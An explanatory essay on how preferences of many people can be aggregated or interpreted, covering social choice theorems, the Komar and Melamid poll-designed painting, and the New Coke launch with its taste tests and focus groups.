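# Adding up preferences or interpreting them: how a system acting for many people can find out what they want

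## Two ways to find out what a population wants

Preference aggregation means turning the preferences of many people into one result, such as a law, a menu, or the behaviour of an AI system with millions of users. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure for doing this, such as taking an average or a majority vote. Social choice theory, the field between economics and philosophy that studies such rules, goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and took its modern form in the 1950s. Someone who acts for a population can also use interpretation, which means trying to work out from what people say and do what they mean and would endorse. A good family doctor does this with one patient at a time, but it is much harder to do for a million people.

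Suppose an office manager asks forty people what to stock in the kitchen, and thirty-one write "crisps". The manager counts the slips correctly and buys crisps, and the box is empty by Thursday every week. Two months later, most of the thirty-one wish the crisps would go away. They had answered honestly, but they wrote down the first thing that came to mind and didn't picture themselves eating a bag a day. They were hungry by four o'clock because the canteen closes at half past one, and with a little thought they would have asked for a later lunch.

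The slips record stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. The empty box is evidence of a revealed preference, which is what people's choices, clicks or ratings suggest they want. The later lunch reflects an informed preference, which is what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. In the office kitchen, people's behaviour only confirms what they said. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on how machines can learn preferences, gives a similar example of a smart pantry that records its owner taking Doritos whenever they are there and infers that the owner likes them. The owner would rather eat something healthier but gives in out of habit.

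*How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which choices are more likely to depart from a person's actual interests: the person chose passively, the choice was complex, they had little experience of it, a third party was marketing to them, or the costs and benefits fell at different times. When choice is passive, for example, people who must opt in to a scheme can end up with very different outcomes from people who must opt out of it. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) examines what their preference is in that case. Beshears and colleagues would still use behaviour, but combine it with other evidence, including what people report and what they choose when they have to make an active decision.

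Informed preference is the hardest of the three to determine, because nobody can observe it directly, and it may not settle what a person wants. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Someone who long ago stopped wanting what she could not have may know every relevant fact and still ask for very little. Extrapolated volition goes further than informed preference. It is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be.

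### Rousseau's two wills

Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew an early form of the distinction in *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter headed *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* in the Standard Ebooks edition, he separates the will of all, which is "no more than a sum of particular wills", from the general will, which "considers only the common interest". He argues that people always will their own good but do not always see what it is. According to *The will of all*, a University of Waterloo lecture on the chapter, what is in the common interest is a matter of fact, which most people may or may not know. A vote can therefore get it wrong.

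Rousseau still derives the general will from a count, not from an interpreter's judgment. He says that when the pluses and minuses among the particular wills cancel out, the general will remains as the sum of the differences. He thinks the result would always be right if citizens had adequate information and deliberated without communicating with one another. Factions spoil this because their members vote as one, which leaves only as many votes as there are factions. Condorcet proved a similar result two decades later. If each member of a group is more likely than not to judge a question of fact correctly, and they judge independently, the majority verdict of a large enough group is almost certainly correct.

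The worry arises when somebody announces the general will on the people's behalf without taking a count. Rousseau wrote that a citizen whom the state compels to follow the general will is "forced to be free". LitCharts' study guide to *The Social Contract* illustrates this with taxes and military service.

### The case for adding up

A count protects people against that kind of announcement. Every slip in the office box weighs the same, whoever wrote it. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites his theorem as an early case of identifying a rule uniquely by its properties. Anyone with the slips can also check a count by repeating it, whereas two honest interpreters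 may read the same slips and disagree, with no procedure to settle who is right.

Behavioural economists who want to correct people's mistakes often assume that each person has "true" preferences that error distorts. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, argues that this idea has no empirical grounding. He gives the example of a prize-winner who can take €100 for certain or a coin toss between nothing and €250. The coin toss looks attractive when both options are seen as gains, but less so to someone who already feels €100 richer and sees it as a bet that loses €100 or gains €150. The same person may choose differently under the two descriptions, and Sugden maintains that it is a mistake to ask which choice is the true one. An adviser who picks one anyway is presenting a value judgment as a finding.

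That objection seems right for the prize-winner, who has all the facts. It is weaker for the people in the office, who didn't know how many bags they would eat. A manager could tell them that without any theory of anyone's true self.

There are also practical arguments for aggregation. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect that combining many people's input in a principled way would make AI systems fairer, reduce the risk of missing something important, and make the result more widely accepted.

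### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this shows that adding is the correct operation. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument for that in 1955, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, rebuild it using fruit. Their version of the theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory. That is, each outcome has a number, its utility, and one prospect is better than another for that person when the average of its utilities, weighted by probability, is higher.
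- The evaluation for the group as a whole follows expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better for the group. This is the Pareto principle, applied to prospects before anyone knows how they will turn out.

It follows that the value of any outcome for the group is a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals.

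Each person's utilities come from their choices between gambles. If Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, bananas have utility 1 for her and coconuts 0. If she is indifferent between a certain apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, the apple has utility 0.6. Bob also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and a strawberry has utility 0.8 for him. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Where on that scale is the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

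Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit Ann and Bob get. Under the "together" plan, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. Under the "apart" plan, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both plans give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The plans are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good for the group. Tails is worth nothing under the together plan, so that plan is worth half the value of Ann's apple and Bob's strawberry together. The apart plan is worth half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. Since the plans are equal in value, the apple and strawberry together are worth the sum of their separate values.

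When only Ann's fruit varies, the group's evaluation has to follow hers, so giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is worth 0.6 times as much as giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The value of the second allocation is Ann's weight, and Bob's weight is found in the same way. If each weight is a half, the answer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7.

An egalitarian will object at the coin toss. The together plan always leaves Ann and Bob about equally happy or about equally unhappy with their fruit, while the apart plan always leaves one of them with a coconut, and under the Pareto principle that difference does not matter. Another gap is that the theorem guarantees that the weights exist but does not determine what they are. Making them equal requires the further premises that one person's well-being is comparable with another's and that it does not matter who has which level of it. Amartya Sen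 raised a third difficulty, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept: utilities that come from gambles need not be proportional to how well off a person is, and if they are not, a sum of utilities is not a sum of well-being.

The proof holds whichever version of Ann's preferences is used. Harsanyi noted in a footnote that a reader who distrusts what consumers actually want could substitute the preferences those consumers would have with perfect information and careful logic. Adding up and interpreting can therefore be combined, by interpreting each person's preferences first and then adding up the results.

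### Majorities that go in a circle

Harsanyi's sum needs utilities, but most real procedures collect much less, often only a ranking. Here is how three people in the office might rank three snacks.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | apples | biscuits | crisps |
| Emil | biscuits | crisps | apples |
| Farah | crisps | apples | biscuits |

Apples beat biscuits by two votes to one, with Dina and Farah in favour. Biscuits beat crisps with the votes of Dina and Emil, and crisps beat apples with the votes of Emil and Farah. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. There is no majority winner, also called a Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. If the manager holds the votes one after another and drops the loser each time, the result depends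 on the order. Crisps win if the first vote is between apples and biscuits, and apples win if it is between biscuits and crisps. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, and it is the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

Larger electorates have the same problem. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with twenty-three voters and three options in which each option wins under some respectable rule, so the choice of rule decides the winner even though the ballots stay the same. C wins under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. A wins if the option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to the next choice. B wins under a method that ignores the narrowest majority in the circle.

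### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, who had done the work as a graduate student, showed that no cleverer rule would get round the problem. Arrow considered every rule that takes in a ranking from each person and puts out a ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result whatever rankings people happen to have.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
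- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, regardless of everyone else.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks apples against biscuits depends only on how each person ranks apples against biscuits, and not on where anyone puts crisps.

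With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The political scientist William Riker and others took this to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That reading depends heavily on the independence condition, which is the least obvious of the five. Gerry Mackie's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the public's ranking of Gore against Bush in the 2000 American presidential election. The condition reasonably prevents that ranking from depending on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but it also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Pearce (2021) goes further in *Individual and Social Welfare*, arguing that imposing independence was a mistake, and so was the profession's habit of treating the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

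The theorem also applies only to rankings. If Dina slightly prefers biscuits to apples and Emil cannot stand apples, their ballots look the same. Arrow left out strength of preference on purpose because he held that different people's utilities cannot be compared, which makes adding them meaningless. Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not escape the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people. If they can, sums like Harsanyi's become possible again. Grades can help too. If people mark each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible" and the group ranks the options by their middle grade, the method meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, although much depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good".

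Voters can also avoid a circle if they agree about what is at stake. Suppose three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as second best. Warm beats hot with the votes of Mama and Baby, and beats cold with the votes of Papa and Baby. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority votes never form a circle when the number of voters is odd, the options lie along one line, and each voter likes options less the further they are, in either direction, from a favourite point. Deliberation, a structured discussion in which people hear reasons and may change their minds before deciding, sometimes brings a group closer to this pattern, according to evidence that Christian List and colleagues published in 2013.

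### A bad rule or a bad question

Arrow's problem takes people's rankings as given, and whether those rankings express what people want is a separate question. Companies train language models on human judgments, which is itself a form of aggregation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Conitzer and colleagues ask both how to combine these judgments and how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, press the second question, warning that a total of the preferences people express may not track their welfare or what they value.

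A result can fail because of how the answers were combined or because of what was collected. Dina, Emil and Farah may each have known exactly what they wanted when they ranked their snacks, but the group still has no ranking, so the fault lies in the combining. In the kitchen order, thirty-one of the forty slips had "crisps" written on them and any sensible rule would return crisps, so the fault lies in what the manager collected. A rough way to tell the cases apart is to apply a different rule to the same answers and see whether the complaint goes away. This is only rough because a rule can use only the information that was collected. A manager who asks only for rankings won't learn that Emil cannot stand apples, so no rule can take that into account.

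## A painting designed by opinion poll

In December 1993, the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid paid a polling firm to ask Americans what they liked in a picture. They then painted a picture from the answers and called it *America's Most Wanted*. The two had met as students in Moscow, made their names by mocking official Soviet art, and settled in the United States in 1978. They had support for the poll from the Nation Institute, a non-profit tied to the magazine *The Nation*.

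### The poll and the canvas

According to the Dia Center for the Arts, a New York foundation that later put the project online, the Boston firm Marttila & Kiley telephoned 1,001 adults in the forty-eight contiguous states for the poll between 10 and 21 December. The firm chose households at random, including those with unlisted numbers, and a typical interview took twenty-four minutes. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the pair spent $40,000.

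These are some of the main answers, from Dia Center for the Arts' *List of USA Survey Results*:

| Question | Most popular answer | Next or opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | blue, 44% | green, 12% |
| Setting | outdoors, 88% | indoors, 5% |
| Outdoor scene | lakes, rivers and oceans, 49% | forests, 19% |
| Style | traditional, 64% | modern, 25% |
| Treatment | realistic, 60% | "different-looking", 30% |
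| Animals | wild, 51% | domestic, 27% |
| Number of people | a group, 48% | one person, 34% |
| Clothing | fully clothed, 68% | partially clothed, 13% |
| Composition | as simple as possible, 71% | busy, 17% |

*Komar and Melamid's Handmade Version of AI-generated Art* (Seemel, 2026) gives the canvas size as 24 by 32 inches, about the size of a dishwasher, which 67% of respondents had favoured. *Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste* (Dissanayake, 1998) describes a lake under a cloudy sky with hills behind, in the manner of a nineteenth-century landscape. Some casually dressed people and a few children are out for the day. The scene also includes George Washington, a pair of deer and a yawning hippopotamus. The companion picture, *America's Least Wanted*, is a thickly textured abstraction of stark geometric shapes in gold, orange, peach and teal.

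An exhibition text from the University Art Museum explains that the artists sized each element by its share of the votes. Blue water and sky cover more than 40% of the surface, close to the 44% of people who named blue as their favourite colour. Other elements match less closely. For example, 51% preferred wild animals, but by the text's figures the wild animal takes up 3% of the picture. The rule is also strange, because people who name a favourite colour haven't said how much of a painting it should cover.

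The philosopher Arthur Danto, who was The Nation's art critic, wrote an essay on the project titled "Can it be the Most Wanted Painting even if nobody Wants it?" (ARTMargins, *This is Not a Book*). His verdict was that "I cannot imagine anyone really wanting it as a painting" (The Attic, *Art by Popular Demand*). This was one critic's opinion, and other reactions varied. When Russian television asked public figures about the Russian version, a regional army commander approved of it and a nationalist leader did not (Ross, 1995, *Poll Stars*).

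### Melamid's diagnosis

Melamid was shocked by how unsurprising the results were. He had expected something quite different after working in Bayonne, New Jersey, where he and Komar had a studio next to a carpet warehouse. Truck drivers, delivery men and people buying rugs could watch them paint, and some wanted to buy what they saw. One young man offered $1,000 for a picture that Melamid described to The Nation as "a normal, elite painting", with nothing kitschy about it. The only shop in Bayonne that sold pictures stocked landscapes Melamid thought were terrible, and he wondered whether people bought them because they liked them or because nothing else was for sale.

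He concluded that people in Bayonne could not say exactly what they wanted, but that seeing artists at work gave them ideas of what was possible. A telephone interview does not give people such ideas. "I think it was the fault of the poll, not the people," he said, adding that perhaps people have to be shown. He thought about buying a van and driving around the country, making art among them.

On this account, the problem was that the pollsters collected stated preferences, and people can only state a preference for something they can think of. But the way the artists combined the answers was also at fault, and could have spoiled the painting even if all 1,001 respondents had known exactly what they wanted.

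### How everyone can get their last choice

Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah are choosing a picture for the office kitchen. It can have water in it or not, people or not, and animals or not, which makes eight possible pictures. Each of them wants exactly two of the three features:

| | Water | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | yes | yes | no |
| Emil | yes | no | yes |
| Farah | no | yes | yes |
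| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 |

All three think a picture with every feature would be cluttered, and they rank it last of the eight, below even the picture with none of the features. Yet each feature wins its vote by two to one, so the office hangs the picture all three like least, even though everyone voted honestly and had enough information.

Applying a different rule to the same answers, the test used for the snack orders, helps here only if the manager has kept the three slips whole. A rule that picked one complete slip, even at random, would give somebody a favourite picture and avoid a cluttered one. The manager couldn't apply that rule to the totals for each feature, because they don't record which answers came from the same person. At a public meeting in Ithaca, New York, Komar asked a statistics professor about this kind of loss. If Komar ate a chicken and Melamid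 ate none, would the statistics show that they had eaten half a chicken each? According to ARTMargins, the professor replied that his method dealt with chicken consumption in general, not individual eating habits.

Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker studied the same difficulty in referendums in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998). One of their examples has thirteen voters and three proposals. Nine voters want exactly one proposal to pass, three for each proposal. Three other voters each want a different pair to pass, and one voter wants all three. Every proposal then has six supporters and seven opponents, so all three fail, although no voter opposed all three. The paper also examines about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in the 1990 California election, which had twenty-eight propositions, and finds that no voter sided with the winners on every one.

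Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations, so we shouldn't expect many people to have chosen the winning one. A combination that is nobody's first choice could still be everybody's second. We can't tell from the ballots whether voters mind the outcome, because ballots don't record how voters rank the other combinations.

Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou showed in *A Problem with Referendums* (2000) that voting issue by issue can select an outcome that every voter ranks last. They traced the problem to preferences that are not separable. A person's preferences are separable if what they want on one issue doesn't depend on how the other issues turn out. Dina's are not, because she wants water in a picture with people, but would rather leave it out if the picture also has animals.

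If everyone's preferences were separable, issue-by-issue voting could never produce a picture that everyone ranks last. A person with separable preferences ranks a picture last only if it goes against them on every feature. Every option that wins a majority vote has at least one supporter, so the final picture gives that person what they want on at least one feature.

Tastes in painting are far from separable. The Dia Center for the Arts published letters from visitors to the project's website, many of whom had taken an online version of the survey and complained about this. One asked how anyone could choose between hard edges and soft curves without a context, since he liked geometric shapes in a Diebenkorn and soft curves in a Klee or a Morandi. Others pointed out that asking whether people prefer wild or domestic animals assumes the painting will have animals in it. The artists replied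 by asking which kind the visitor would prefer "if you had to look at a painting of an animal". So the 51% who chose wild animals in the telephone poll had not asked for a painting with an animal in it.

Dissanayake, who writes on the evolution of the arts, argues more generally that people respond to the combination of qualities in a work and to what the artist has done with them, so a list of favourite features is a poor guide to which works will move anyone. She thinks formulaic films that include sex, riches, adventure and a villain fail for the same reason.

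One remedy Lacy and Niou considered is to hold the votes one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. Suppose water and people have already won when the office votes on animals. All three now know that adding animals would give them the clutter, so they all vote against it. The drawback, as with the snack votes, is that the order matters. If water and animals had won first, the three would have voted against adding people instead.

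### Three judges and a contract

Courts have a version of the problem, and they cannot blame it on taste. A plaintiff sues for breach of contract. Under the law the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges hear the case:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
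| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is logically consistent, but the bottom row is not. The defendant has to pay if the court votes on the two questions of law and fact and derives the verdict from the results, but owes nothing if the court votes directly on liability. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox.

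This happened in the United States Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), in which a man convicted of murder argued that his confession to a prison informant was coerced. The justices found, five to four, that it was. A different five held that a conviction may stand despite a coerced confession if admitting the confession was a harmless error. The court then found, five to three, that the error in this case was not harmless, so Fulminante got a new trial. But only four justices held views that led to that result. Four others thought the confession was not coerced, and Antonin Scalia thought it was coerced but harmless. Anthony Kennedy, who saw no coercion, cast the deciding vote by accepting the majority's finding on that point and supporting a new trial against his own view of the case.

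In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all of these. Each person accepts either a proposition or its negation, never contradicts themselves, and accepts whatever follows from the rest of what they accept. List and Pettit asked for a rule whose collective judgments are complete and logical in the same way, and which meets three conditions:

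- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of logical individual judgments.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping the judgments of any two people leaves the result unchanged.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

No such rule exists. This result is related to Arrow's theorem but concerns judgments instead of rankings, and for three judges the proof is short. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, and that a given number has the same effect whatever the proposition. In the table, two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two deny that there was both. If two supporters are enough, the court accepts all three statements and contradicts itself. If two are not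 enough, the court cannot accept that there was a contract, so for completeness it must accept that there was none, which only Judge 3 believes. That makes one supporter enough, so the court must also accept Judge 1's belief that there was both a contract and a breach, which contradicts its finding that there was no contract.

A court has to give up at least one of these conditions. A court that votes on the premises and deduces the verdict gives up systematicity, because it treats liability differently from the other questions. One that votes only on the verdict gives up completeness, because it has no collective view on whether there was a contract. Majority voting does stay consistent if the judges can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The judges in the table don't meet this condition, which resembles Duncan Black's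 condition about options along a line.

The office can avoid this problem more easily than the court can. Dina, Emil and Farah don't need a collective opinion on water, so they can ignore the features and vote on whole pictures. A court owes the parties its reasons, and later courts will want to know what it decided about the contract, so voting only on the outcome would leave out information it needs to give them.

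### Who chose the hippopotamus

The University Art Museum text concludes from the painting that Komar and Melamid have "clearly demonstrated" why nobody can produce or evaluate art by democratic standards. This conclusion depends on the painting being what the poll respondents asked for, which is only partly true.

The artists made choices that the poll results did not require. Respondents preferred a picture as simple as possible to a busy one full of people or objects, by 71% to 17%, but the artists included holidaymakers, children, deer, a hippopotamus and George Washington. Nobody asked for Washington, and half of the respondents said it made no difference whether the people in a painting were famous. The artists seem to have added him because of a follow-up question that began "If you prefer famous people", to which 56% answered with figures from long ago. The hippopotamus was not among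 the pollsters' examples of wild animals, which were lions, giraffes and deer. The artists took the template for the landscape from the Italian painter Domenichino, according to ARTMargins.

Komar and Melamid told a correspondent on the Dia Center for the Arts site, "We interpret the overall results, not each question's singular results," and they invited others to interpret the figures themselves. So the best-known illustration of adding up people's wishes is partly an interpretation, made by artists with an agenda. Komar hoped that visitors would be "so horrified that their tastes will gradually change", as ARTMargins quotes him. A painter who wanted to please the respondents could have used the same percentages to paint a quiet lake with two or three people beside it.

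Agreement in the poll was broad. Melamid told The Nation that he and Komar had planned to paint different pictures for different income groups but dropped the idea because every group wanted much the same landscape. Enthusiasm for blue fell as income and education rose, but blue stayed in first place at every level. The Dia Center for the Arts notes that respondents who were richer, better educated or regular museum visitors had less settled preferences, and more often said that their opinion of a work depended on several factors. Later polls abroad gave similar results. Of the eleven countries that Seemel lists, only Holland preferred abstract work.

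This agreement does not show what people would want if they had seen more. Danto thought they had picked up the blue landscape from paintings, prints and calendars. According to the Australian Book Review, the philosopher Denis Dutton rejected that and held that human responses to landscape go back to our distant ancestors. Sales don't show which of them is right. Ross saw that where street sellers in Moscow offered popular paintings, landscapes like Russia's *Most Wanted* still outnumbered everything else, which suggests real demand. But Melamid's question about the shop in Bayonne applies there too, since people can only buy what is on sale.

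A better poll would have asked people to rank whole pictures. In the office example, this would remove the fault. All three people prefer each of the other seven pictures to the clutter, so any rule that meets Arrow's weak Pareto condition would rank it last. The result could still be a tie or a cycle, but only among pictures that somebody wants. But the number of pictures doubles with each added feature. Three features make eight pictures and twenty make more than a million, so in practice somebody has to draw up a shortlist.

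That shortlist still has the fault Melamid named. Looking at pictures is better than answering questions about curves over the telephone, but people can rank only the pictures that somebody thought to include. At the artists' public meetings, people said what they would commission if money were no object, and Seemel reproduces some of the replies. One person wanted a childhood home in Fairbanks, Alaska, with a retired guide dog called Lance playing in the front yard in autumn. Another wanted a portrait of his wife by Modigliani, with their grandchildren in hockey gear by Ben Shahn. No pollster would have put either on a list. The young man in Bayonne could not have described or ranked the picture he offered $1,000 for until he happened to see it being painted.

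## New Coke and the focus group

A focus group is a discussion among a few people, usually six to eight, about a product, an advertisement or a policy. A moderator asks questions and tries to give everyone a turn, and the members also respond to one another. They can explain an answer or take it back, unlike the people who answered the telephone poll behind the *Most Wanted* painting. But eight people are far too few for a count of their answers to mean much. Before the Coca-Cola Company changed the recipe of its main drink in 1985, it held focus groups and also counted the preferences of a very large number of people, and it relied on the count.

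### Red and green buttons

In November 1941 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld invited Robert Merton, a colleague at Columbia University whom he barely knew, to dinner. A government office in Washington had just asked Lazarsfeld to test listeners' reactions to radio programmes meant to raise morale, and after dinner he took Merton to the studio. A dozen or perhaps twenty people sat in rows listening to a recording. They pressed a red button when something annoyed or bored them and a green button when they liked it, and a machine drew their reactions as a curve. An assistant then asked them why they had reacted as they did. Merton thought the assistant was suggesting answers and asking too little about the particular moments people had reacted to, and he passed Lazarsfeld notes about it. Lazarsfeld asked him to show them how to do the interview properly. Merton told this story in a 1987 article,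 which later appeared in Catalan as *Introducció a la segona edició de The Focused Interview* (Merton, 2011).

Merton and his colleagues developed the focused interview partly with groups of soldiers who had watched army training films. Historians have argued that Herta Herzog, a researcher then married to Lazarsfeld, deserves some of the credit.

The buttons produced totals, and the interviews helped explain them. Merton's group also combined counts with interviews in 1943 to study an eighteen-hour radio marathon in which the singer Kate Smith made sixty-five appeals and raised $39 million in war bonds. They interviewed a hundred New Yorkers at home, polled about a thousand more, and used the interviews to interpret the poll. In the 1987 article, Merton insisted that his group had treated what people said in group interviews as a source of new ideas and hypotheses, not as evidence of how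 common a response was.

By then market researchers had been running focus groups for two decades, and Merton was surprised to learn how widespread they had become. The soldiers in his wartime interviews had all just seen the film they were discussing, whereas market researchers often ask people about a product they have to imagine.

### The taste tests

In the 1950s Coke outsold Pepsi two to one. By 1984 its lead had shrunk to 4.9% and it was slightly behind in grocery shops, according to *Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024), which summarises Thomas Oliver's book on the affair. Pepsi had also spent years advertising a blind tasting in which people chose it over Coke by about 52 to 48. Coca-Cola already outspent Pepsi on advertising and sold in more places, so its researchers began to suspect that the taste was the problem.

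The company's chemists came up with a sweeter recipe, and these were the main results. The comparisons with Pepsi come from Kohavi. Those between the two Cokes are figures that Donald Keough, the company's president, gave to reporters, as cited in *Coca-Cola Introduces a New Formula* (Sobel, 2021).

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Old Coke against Pepsi, blind | Pepsi ahead by 10 to 15 points |
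| New Coke against Pepsi, blind | New Coke ahead by 6 to 8 points |
| New Coke against old Coke, blind | New Coke ahead, 55–45 |
| New Coke against old Coke, drinkers told which was which | New Coke ahead, 61–39 |

Coca-Cola's *New Coke*, the company's own history, puts the number of tasters at nearly 200,000.

Coca-Cola's researchers tested the sweeter drink in quantities larger than a sip. They sent two cases of a trial version, in ordinary Coke bottles, to each of 200 households that drank a lot of soft drinks, saying only that it had been "processed differently". The households liked it. This is evidence against the popular explanation that New Coke failed because people like a sweeter drink for one sip but not for a whole can. Kohavi also doubts that professionals would have missed that difference.

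A bigger gap is that preferring one of two drinks is different from agreeing to give up the other. In one focus group, the company's advertising agency came close to asking about this. It asked people to suppose that a new version of "Product X" had done well in a nearby town and was now coming to theirs. They didn't object, but Sobel notes that many apparently assumed they could still buy the old version. The question may have been so vague because Coca-Cola was keeping its plans secret.

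Some people saw trouble coming. The Branding Journal's *New Coke* describes a 1982 survey in which the company asked 2,000 people in ten cities how they would react to a changed Coke. By Sobel's account, about 12% of those who favoured Coke said they would be distressed if it were no longer available. Some executives reckoned that half of the 12% would leave, the other half would accept the change, and converts from Pepsi would make up the loss. They counted each unhappy customer as one lost sale at most, and left out the possibility that these customers would talk to the others.

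### Seventy-nine days

On 23 April 1985 the company announced that the new recipe would replace the old one. Roberto Goizueta, the chief executive, called it "the surest move the company ever made". For a few weeks he seemed to be right. Sales were up 8% on the year before, and three quarters of people in one survey said they would buy the new drink again.

By June the company's hotline was taking 1,500 calls a day, up from 400. According to Coca-Cola, a man in San Antonio drove to a bottler and bought $1,000 worth of the old drink, and a protest group, the Old Cola Drinkers of America, claimed 100,000 recruits. The group's founder took two informal blind tests, in which he either couldn't tell the two Cokes apart or preferred the new one. Sales fell in June. On 11 July, seventy-nine days after the launch, the company announced that it would bring back the old recipe as Coca-Cola Classic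 and sell it alongside the new one, which it dropped in 2002.

The tests seem to have been right about the taste. After the launch, the head of market research found that new Coke still beat Pepsi in blind tests, but Pepsi won overwhelmingly when people could see the brands. Keough overheard somebody at his country club say that he liked the new drink but would be damned if he'd let Coca-Cola know. Mother Jones' *New Coke Didn’t Fail. It Was Murdered* argues that the drink tasted fine and that a Southern rebellion killed it.

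If that is right, a minority overruled a majority, but the change may still have done more harm than good, because the tests recorded only which drink each person preferred and not how strongly. Suppose a hundred drinkers split 55–45 in favor of the new recipe, and twelve of the forty-five are devoted to the old one. If the fifty-five each gain one unit of well-being from the change, the devoted twelve each lose two, and the remaining thirty-three each lose one, the total is 55 − 24 − 33 = −2, a net loss. These numbers are invented, but they show that a sum like Harsanyi's can go against a clear majority even when nobody's feelings are very extreme.

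Coca-Cola also didn't have to choose one cola for everyone, the way a legislature has to pass one law. It could have sold both. The executives considered this and rejected it, partly because two Cokes would split the sales and let Pepsi become the number one soft drink. That reason had little to do with what drinkers wanted.

### What the focus groups had shown

The New Coke focus groups picked up people's hostility to changing the drink. Damn Interesting reports that about 11% of the people who tried the samples were hostile to the change, including some who had preferred the new flavour in blind tasting, and that their indignation put pressure on everyone else in the focus groups. *Focus Group Composition in Heterogeneous Populations* (Deis, 2013) recounts that the company set the groups aside because members were herding around the people who opposed the change, which made their answers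 look contaminated. This fits poorly with the usual lesson drawn from New Coke, that market research can't measure emotion. Keough drew much the same lesson, saying that all the money and skill put into the research could not reveal how attached people were to the old drink.

The researchers had good reason to worry about conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the replies followed the actors, although people judging alone almost never made the mistake. In a 1966 experiment by M. Venkatesan, people asked to pick the best men's suit tended to go along with three confederates who had confidently agreed on one. Asking eight people separately is therefore a better way to learn what each of them thinks than asking them as a group.

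Robert Schindler, a marketing professor, argued in *The Real Lesson of New Coke* (1992) that Coca-Cola needed to know how people's opinions would change once they heard from others. People interviewed separately give their opinions before they have heard anyone else's. But people discuss a change to a famous drink with their families, read about it in the newspaper and joke about it at work, so their opinions after a month will depend partly on other people's. In a focus group, the same process happens in one room over an hour or two. On this view, the groups' most valuable result was the spread of hostility from a few members to the rest, because the same thing happened on a larger scale that summer.

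Deis turned the idea into a simple model. Supporters of a change start with an opinion of 1 and opponents start at 0, but the opponents hold their opinion more firmly. When two people meet, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their old one and the one they hear. In one of his examples, everyone gives the opinion they hear a weight of 1, while supporters give their own opinion a weight of 1 and opponents give theirs a weight of 9. When a supporter meets an opponent, the supporter drops to (1 × 1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, while the opponent rises only to (9 × 0 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.1. Their average falls from 0.5 to 0.3. As people keep meeting, the population settles on an opinion lower than the average a survey would have found at the start.

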